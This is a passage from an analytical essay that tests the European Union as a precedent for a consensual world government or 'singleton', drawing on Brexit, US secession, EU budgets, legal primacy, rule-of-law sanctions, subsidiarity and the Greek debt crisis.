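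A world union would have no outside rival to fear and no outside protector to reassure its members about one another. This matters less if Moravcsik or Haas is right, because even without an enemy, countries can profit from trade and one common rule can create a need for another. But those explanations fit a union that regulates markets, and they don't explain how states would come to give up control of their weapons, which the Europeans declined to do even with the Soviet army nearby and the United States urging them on. The objection therefore doesn't much weaken the EU as a precedent for a world market with common rules, but the EU is a poor precedent for a world authority over security.

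Slantchev argues that small groups find it easier to cooperate, especially when they can keep the benefits from outsiders, so larger organizations usually ask less of their members. The EU is a partial exception, since it took on more powers as it grew from six members to 27, though some members stayed out of some of them. In a world union, the threat of exclusion might persuade the last few countries to join, since they would have no alternative, but it would do little to persuade the first few.

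### How Britain left

Britain joined late, in 1973, and was often a reluctant member. In a 1975 referendum, 67% of voters chose to stay. On 23 June 2016, 51.9% voted to leave, on a turnout of 72%.

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, which the Lisbon Treaty introduced, sets out how a member state leaves. The state decides to leave according to its own constitution and notifies the European Council. It then has two years to negotiate the terms of its departure, unless it and all the other members agree to more time. If they reach no agreement by then, its membership ends anyway, so the other members can make leaving unpleasant but cannot forbid it.

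Britain gave notice on 29 March 2017 that it would leave the EU. In December 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that Britain could cancel its notice and stay without anyone's permission. The House of Commons rejected the withdrawal agreement three times in early 2019, and the EU extended the deadline three times. Britain left on 31 January 2020 with a revised agreement, and followed most EU rules until the end of that year. Much of the delay came from disagreement within Britain about what should replace membership, and from the need to avoid a hard border between Northern Ireland and the Republic.

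Britain left the EU lawfully and peacefully, but leaving was costly. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, compares Britain with similar economies and draws on surveys of British companies. It estimates that by 2025 Brexit had reduced British output by 6% to 8% and investment by 12% to 18%. Such figures depend on a guess about how Britain would have done inside the EU. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, has used a smaller figure, a 4% long-run loss of productivity.

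Britain is now trying to recover some of what it lost. At a summit on 20 November 2026, it agreed with the EU to end border checks on plant and animal products, link their carbon markets, and let 100,000 young adults from each side live and work on the other side for up to three years. Associated Press' *UK and EU strike deals on trade and travel* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the deals could add 0.5% to output, which is less than a tenth of the loss that Bloom and colleagues estimate. In return, Britain has to accept some EU rules, although it no longer votes on them. Burnham has said that rejoining should be an option, but it would need the agreement of all 27 members. Rutter, in *UK-EU Reset*, compares Britain's relationship with the EU to Canada's easier one and concludes that it is much harder to improve relations with a former member.

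If a country that leaves loses only what membership provided, I don't think that makes membership much less voluntary. A country that stays because it values the market is consenting in the ordinary way. It would be different if the EU had threatened to blockade Britain or had sent troops.

It was easier for Britain to leave the EU than it would be for Scotland to leave Britain. Scotland voted 62% to 38% to remain in the EU but had to leave with the rest of Britain. In 2022 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that the Scottish Parliament could not hold a referendum on independence without the agreement of the parliament in London.

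### The right to leave and the power to last

Brexit is probably the best evidence that the EU rests on consent. But it also makes the EU look less like a singleton, because the EU could not stop a nuclear-armed member with about an eighth of its population from becoming an independent power next door.

The EU could let Britain leave because it already had independent neighbours, and Britain became one more. A singleton has no independent neighbours, so if a strong member left and kept its weapons, there would again be two powers at the top and the singleton would no longer exist. Wendt gives a similar reason for thinking that a stable world state must prevent states from opting out.

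One way round the problem would be to let members leave most of the union but not all of it. A country might withdraw from the common market and the common courts while still accepting inspectors and limits on its weapons. Members would then keep much of the freedom to leave that Britain used. But the EU has never tried this, because it has never controlled its members' weapons.

Alternatively, states could agree at the start that none of them could leave. As the United States shows, this can lead to pressure on reluctant states to join. Its constitution took effect once nine of the 13 states had ratified it, but only among those that had. Rhode Island's voters rejected it in 1788 by more than ten to one. A state convention ratified it in 1790, by 34 votes to 32, after the United States Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with the state. Irish critics of the second referendums might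 see a similarity to their own country's experience.

The US constitution said nothing about leaving the union. When 11 southern states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, mainly to protect slavery, the federal government fought a four-year war to keep them, in which more than 600,000 soldiers died. Although the union had formed by agreement, the Supreme Court held in 1869 that a state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the other states.

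The Civil War also ended slavery, so it is not simply a warning. The union's founding consent was incomplete, since nearly a fifth of the population in 1790 was enslaved and had not been asked. A right to leave protects states from the union, but it may also make it harder for anyone to stop a state's government from mistreating its people.

Both the United States and the EU formed by agreement, but only the United States has been able to stop its members from leaving. It might therefore be a better precedent than the EU for a singleton formed by consent, provided one accepts that it went to war in 1861 to keep the states that had seceded.

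### Seventy-five years for one region

European integration has also been slow. The six founders had about 160 million people in 1951, or roughly 6% of humanity. After 75 years, the union has 27 members and a little over 5%. Enlargement has added more than 100 million people since 2004, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enlargement gains momentum as ‘finish line’ in sight for Montenegro talks* (2026), but the population of the rest of the world has grown faster.

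Bostrom describes a much faster route, in which a single agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), and then use it to stop everyone else from catching up. It would not need the agreement of 27 governments, let alone nearly 200. If such a breakthrough is possible, a union that grows by unanimous treaty could easily be overtaken by a singleton that nobody had agreed to.

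Jebari and Adler ask whether world unity would come too late to protect humanity from extinction. They admit that nobody can answer with certainty, but they expect unity, if it comes at all, to take a few centuries rather than millennia. They point to the growth of international institutions over the past 50 years and to trade, which rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022, counting imports and exports. The institutions are weaker evidence than the trade figures, since one of their examples is the International Criminal Court, which the United States, China and Russia have not joined.

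A few centuries is a long time at the level of risk they discuss. If the chance of catastrophe is one in six per century, it comes to about 31% over two centuries and 42% over three. A union that took that long to form could still make the future much safer, but humanity would first have to survive until then without that protection.

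## Whether the EU has a singleton's powers, and what keeps it plural

Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes two powers. The EU barely has the first, which is the ability to prevent threats to its own supremacy. The second is control over such things as taxation and territory, and the EU's control is very uneven. It can stop two of Europe's largest companies from merging, but it cannot levy an income tax.

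### A small budget and strong rules

The EU's current long-term budget equals 1.11% of its members' national income. National governments in the EU spend about half of their countries' income, and the US federal government spends more than a fifth of American output.

The next budget, for 2028 to 2034, may be no bigger. The Commission's plan comes to nearly €2 trillion (Council of the EU, *The EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034*, 2026). *Why Four Governments Resist the EU's 2028-2034 Budget* (Silva, 2026) puts that at 1.26% of national income, including the repayment of earlier borrowing. Excluding those repayments, Parliament wants 1.27%, while the president of the European Council proposed 0.97% in November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan*, 2026). Any of the 27 governments can veto the result, and Parliament must also consent.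 The leaders failed to agree in late November and planned to try again in December (El Folio, *La UE no logra acordar su presupuesto y se cita en diciembre*, 2026).

The EU also cannot raise money on its own authority. Most of its revenue comes from national contributions in proportion to income, and the rest mainly from customs duties, a share linked to value-added tax and a charge on unrecycled plastic packaging. All member governments must agree to a new source of revenue, and every member state must then ratify it. Negotiators are discussing levies on digital platforms, crypto-assets and online gambling, and one of Parliament's negotiators put the target for new revenue at €60 billion a year or more.

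The EU's borrowing has grown faster than its taxation. In 2020 the members agreed to borrow up to €750 billion (in 2018 prices) together to recover from the pandemic, and many governments insisted that this was a one-off. In 2025 they agreed to borrow twice more, €150 billion to lend to members for weapons and €90 billion for Ukraine.

The budget understates the EU's power, because rules cost the EU little to make and other people pay to follow them. The EU sets a single tariff, and its members cannot sign their own trade agreements. In 2019 the Commission stopped Siemens and Alstom from merging their train businesses, although the German and French governments both wanted them to. It also ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. Ireland fought the order for eight years and lost in 2024. The European Central Bank sets one interest rate for the 21 countries that use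 the euro, and no government may give it instructions.

A singleton that only guaranteed security could also manage with a small budget, but security is the area where the EU has the least authority.

### Force and territory

The EU has no army. Since 2007 it has kept "battlegroups" of about 1,500 soldiers on standby, but it has never sent one into action. A newer force of up to 5,000 consists of national units, and each government may withhold its own. Europol, the EU's police agency, cannot arrest anyone, because the treaties leave coercion to national authorities. Frontex, the border agency, has its own armed officers, but they work under the command of the country that hosts them.

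Wendt would say that it doesn't matter who owns the forces as long as a common authority decides when to use them. He points out that American states have their own police and national guards. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used his state's National Guard to keep nine black pupils out of a school in Little Rock, in defiance of a federal court. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in paratroopers, and the pupils went to school. If a member state used soldiers to defy the Court of Justice, the EU would have no troops to send and no right to take command of the national army.

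The members also control their own territory. Greenland left the European Community in 1985 after a referendum but remained part of the Danish kingdom. In 1990 the Community gained 16 million people without an accession treaty when East Germany joined West Germany. Legally, the whole island of Cyprus joined the EU in 2004, but Turkish troops have controlled the north since 1974, and EU law does not apply there in practice.

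### The last word in law

The EU has no soldiers to enforce its judgments, so it depends on national courts to apply its law. They mostly do, largely because of *Costa v ENEL* (1964), a dispute over an electricity bill. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, refused to pay 1,925 lire because he thought Italy's nationalization of the electricity industry broke the Treaty of Rome. Italy's Constitutional Court held that the nationalization law prevailed because it was later than the treaty. The European Court of Justice disagreed. It reasoned that the states had permanently limited their sovereign rights by creating a shared legal order, and that shared law would mean little if each state could override it with a later statute.

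This doctrine, called primacy, is not in the main text of the treaties. The failed constitution would have included it there, but the Lisbon Treaty put it in an attached declaration.

National constitutional courts accept the primacy of EU law in most cases but reserve the right to make exceptions. In its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, Germany's Constitutional Court approved the treaty but held that the member states remain its masters, so the court would check whether EU institutions had exceeded the powers conferred on them. In May 2020 it found for the first time that they had. The European Central Bank (ECB) had bought more than €2 trillion of government bonds, and the Court of Justice had approved the purchases. The German court ruled that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed side effects such as those on savers, and that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in its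 judgment. Germany's central bank would have to stop buying after three months unless the ECB gave a proper explanation. The ECB handed over documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The Commission began proceedings against Germany but dropped them in December 2021, after the German government promised to respect primacy.

In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal went further, ruling at the prime minister's request that parts of the Treaty on European Union itself conflicted with the Polish constitution, mainly where they allowed the Court of Justice to judge how Poland ran its courts. The governing party had filled the tribunal with its own nominees, some of them appointed irregularly. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that the ruling had broken EU law and that the tribunal was not an independent court.

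The German judges objected to one programme and accepted a face-saving solution, while the Polish judges rejected a basic duty of membership. But in both cases the national court claimed the right to decide where the EU's powers end, a right the EU also claims. EU law therefore lacks the single final decision-maker that a singleton would have, and the competing claims coexist mainly because both sides usually avoid a direct confrontation over them.

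### Disciplining a member without force

The EU's heaviest political sanction is suspending a member's voting rights, which Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows if the member seriously and persistently breaches the union's values. All the other governments must first agree that the breach exists. The Commission started the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018. Each country promised to veto sanctions on the other, and neither lost its voting rights.

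Fines are easier to impose. In October 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a new chamber for disciplining judges, and later halved the daily fine. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money, eventually more than €500 million, from Poland's EU funds. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022, although the judges' other complaints continued.

The EU has had the most effect by withholding money. Since 2021, the Council has been able to suspend funds by qualified majority if a breach of the rule of law puts the EU's budget at risk, so one government friendly to the accused member can't block the decision. In December 2022 the Council froze about €6.3 billion for Hungary because of weaknesses in public contracts, conflicts of interest and the prosecution of corruption. The Commission also held back pandemic recovery money from Hungary and Poland.

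Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary made some reforms in response, but it also had a veto to trade. In December 2023 the Commission released €10.2 billion of other frozen funds, citing new laws on the courts. A day later Orbán left the room while the other leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine, which he had threatened to block. The Commission denied that there was a bargain.

Much larger changes followed the election of April 2026, in which Péter Magyar defeated Orbán. Magyar made recovering the money a priority, according to Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026). His government says it amended more than 100 pieces of legislation within months. The Council released €4.2 billion in October, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). Hungary had already permanently lost most of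 the rest because it missed deadlines for using it. By late November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 conditions for up to €10 billion in recovery money, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026). The unmet condition was a report on its tax rules. The Article 7 case may end as well. Members of the European Parliament were ready to close it, according to the headline of Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026).

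Poland followed a similar course. Voters replaced the governing party in October 2023, and in early 2024 the Commission unlocked up to €137 billion. In May 2024 it closed the Article 7 case, largely because of the new government's plans. Presidents allied with the previous government have since blocked much of the promised court reform.

In both countries, the big concessions came after voters had changed the government. The frozen money may have helped to persuade them, but nobody can separate its effect from that of inflation, corruption or weariness with the government. Freezing money also works best on countries that receive a lot of it from the EU. Germany and the Netherlands pay in more than they get back, so the same threat would put much less pressure on them.

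### How parliaments and courts police subsidiarity

Subsidiarity, the rule that the EU should leave alone what its members can do well enough themselves, has its own enforcement procedure. The Lisbon Treaty gives each national parliament two votes, one for each chamber where there are two. Parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposal breaches subsidiarity. If the objections reach one third of the votes, currently 18 of 54, the Commission must review the proposal, a procedure known as the "yellow card". For criminal justice and police cooperation, one quarter is enough. After the review, the Commission may keep, change or withdraw the proposal, but must give reasons.

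National parliaments have issued three yellow cards since the procedure began in December 2009. The total number of votes allotted to them rose from 54 to 56 when Croatia joined in 2013 and returned to 54 after Brexit.

| Proposal | Votes against | Threshold then | Commission's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to strike, 2012 | 19 of 54 | 18 | Withdrew it | No law |
| European public prosecutor, 2013 | 18 of 56 | 14 | Kept it | 20 states agreed to create the office in 2017 |
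| Pay of posted workers, 2016 | 22 of 56 | 19 | Kept it | Law passed in 2018 |

Even in 2012 the Commission denied that its proposal had breached subsidiarity. It said it was withdrawing the proposal because the Council and Parliament were unlikely to pass it.

The posted workers case shows why the test is hard to apply. A Polish company, for example, may send builders to France for a few months, and the proposal would have entitled them to the same pay as local workers. Ten of the eleven countries whose parliaments objected were in central or eastern Europe, and feared their companies would lose the advantage of lower wages. That is a reasonable objection to the rule itself, but it is difficult to argue that France and Poland could each regulate work that crosses their borders just as well alone.

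A state or a national parliament (acting through its government) can also challenge an adopted law before the Court of Justice. The Court has never annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity. It generally asks only whether the legislators made an obvious error in judging that common action was necessary. It has been stricter about conferral, the rule that the EU has only the powers the treaties give it. In 2000 it struck down a ban on tobacco advertising because the treaties did not allow the EU to pass it as a market rule. In 2025 it annulled two parts of a minimum wage law because they interfered directly with pay.

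Lee's case for a world government relies on a presumption in favour of local regulation. In the EU that presumption, called subsidiarity, has been very easy to overcome. It may still do some good by discouraging officials from proposing some laws, but nobody can count how many it has prevented this way.

The procedure also doesn't apply to rules already in the treaties. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Constitutional Court, argues that EU treaties contain many rules that would be ordinary legislation in a nation state. *Don't Overstretch on Regional Integration* (Kundnani 2019) uses his argument to explain the backlash against EU rules. A new majority in a national democracy can change a competition law it dislikes, but changing an EU treaty rule on competition or free movement requires the agreement of all 27 members. Until they agree, the EU Court of Justice's interpretation stands.

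In 2007 the Court ruled, in cases about a Finnish ferry and a Swedish building site, that strikes and blockades could unlawfully restrict companies' freedom to operate across borders. The Commission proposed its strike law to clarify the balance between that freedom and the right to strike. Trade unions thought the proposal did too little for them, and national parliaments thought the EU should not regulate strikes. The yellow card helped stop the law, but the Court's rulings remained in force.

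### Going ahead without everyone

Members that dislike a policy can sometimes stay out of it, as Denmark has done since its votes on the Maastricht Treaty. Ireland keeps its own border controls and chooses which justice laws to join. When it joined the EU, Sweden promised to adopt the euro, but its voters rejected the currency in 2003, and it has since stayed out by declining to meet one of the entry conditions. Members can also give up an exemption. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, 67% of Danish voters chose to end their country's exemption from common defence.

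A group of at least nine members can also use EU institutions to integrate further, as long as others may join later. The public prosecutor's office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, started this way. Poland and Sweden joined it in 2024, and with Hungary joining, only Denmark and Ireland remain outside. Every member except Malta takes part in a scheme for joint military projects, but each government chooses which projects to join. Nineteen members applied for a share of the €150 billion in EU loans for weapons.

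Funding Ukraine has been a harder test of the method. When leaders agreed on the €90 billion loan in December 2025, they exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from sharing the cost. Hungary still held up the loan in early 2026, because one of the changes needed to guarantee it required unanimity. Silva reports that four governments are now resisting further joint borrowing for Ukraine.

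These arrangements let countries with different wishes stay in one union, but they would be dangerous in a world authority over weapons. A monetary union can carry on if one country keeps its own currency, but if one nuclear power keeps its weapons, the others may decide that they must keep theirs too.

### Restraint or weakness?

The EU has 24 official languages, and its members have very different schools, welfare systems and laws on abortion. A supporter of the European model might credit subsidiarity for this variety, but a sceptic would say that the EU leaves these things alone because it has no power to change them. The best evidence of whether subsidiarity preserves variety therefore comes from policies where the EU does have power.

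The euro is the clearest case. In January 2015 Greek voters elected a government that promised to end the spending cuts attached to the country's earlier rescue loans. In late June, as talks with the lenders broke down, the European Central Bank refused to raise its limit on emergency lending to Greek banks. The government had to close the banks and limit cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the lenders' terms. Eight days later their government accepted terms that were in several ways harsher, in return for up to €86 billion in loans. The new terms covered pensions and taxes, but also Sunday shopping, bakeries and the sale of milk. There was little apparent reason for European supervision of Greek bakeries, but the principle of subsidiarity did not prevent it.

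The Greek debt crisis also offers some evidence that the EU lacks a singleton's powers. Greece had debts it could not pay, and the governments lending to it had to answer to their own voters. Greece could have refused their terms and left the euro, as Germany's finance minister suggested it might do temporarily. The bailout programme ended in 2018. Greece kept its army, its schools and its established church throughout the crisis, though the lenders had little reason to want any of these changed.

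The EU has been more lenient with stronger countries. In 2003 France and Germany were breaking the euro's limit on budget deficits, and the other finance ministers voted to suspend the proceedings against them. This fits Mearsheimer's view that institutions give way to powerful members, though the Siemens and Alstom decision does not.

The sceptic seems mostly right that subsidiarity does little to restrain the EU. The principle does not cover trade or the euro, and it has rarely blocked EU action in other areas. But the EU's weakness only partly explains why it stays plural, because the states made it weak on purpose. The treaties forbid it to harmonize national laws on education and culture, and national governments vote on nearly everything else. These limits hold partly because the member states, unlike a singleton's members, still have the taxes, police and armies they would need to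 resist if the EU ignored the limits.

Federal states offer the best reply to this worry. *A World Government* (Yacoub, 2018) distinguishes a federation from a confederation. In a federation, the constitution guarantees the parts some powers that the centre cannot take away by itself. In a confederation, the centre depends entirely on its members' will. The EU is close to a federation in trade and a confederation in defence. Switzerland, a full federation since 1848, has one army and one foreign policy, but its 26 cantons set their own income taxes and run their own schools, in four national languages. In 1840 Britain merged its two main Canadian colonies, partly to absorb the French-speakers into an English-speaking majority. The attempt failed, and the federation of 1867 gave Quebec its own government. Quebec has kept its language and its French-style civil law.

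A strong centre need not produce uniformity, and Canada's federation protected diversity better than the union it replaced. Much depends on who can change the constitution. In Switzerland, an amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. India's parliament can redraw or abolish a state by ordinary law. In 2019 it split Jammu and Kashmir, until then the country's only Muslim-majority state, into two territories with less self-government, at a time when the state had no elected assembly to object.
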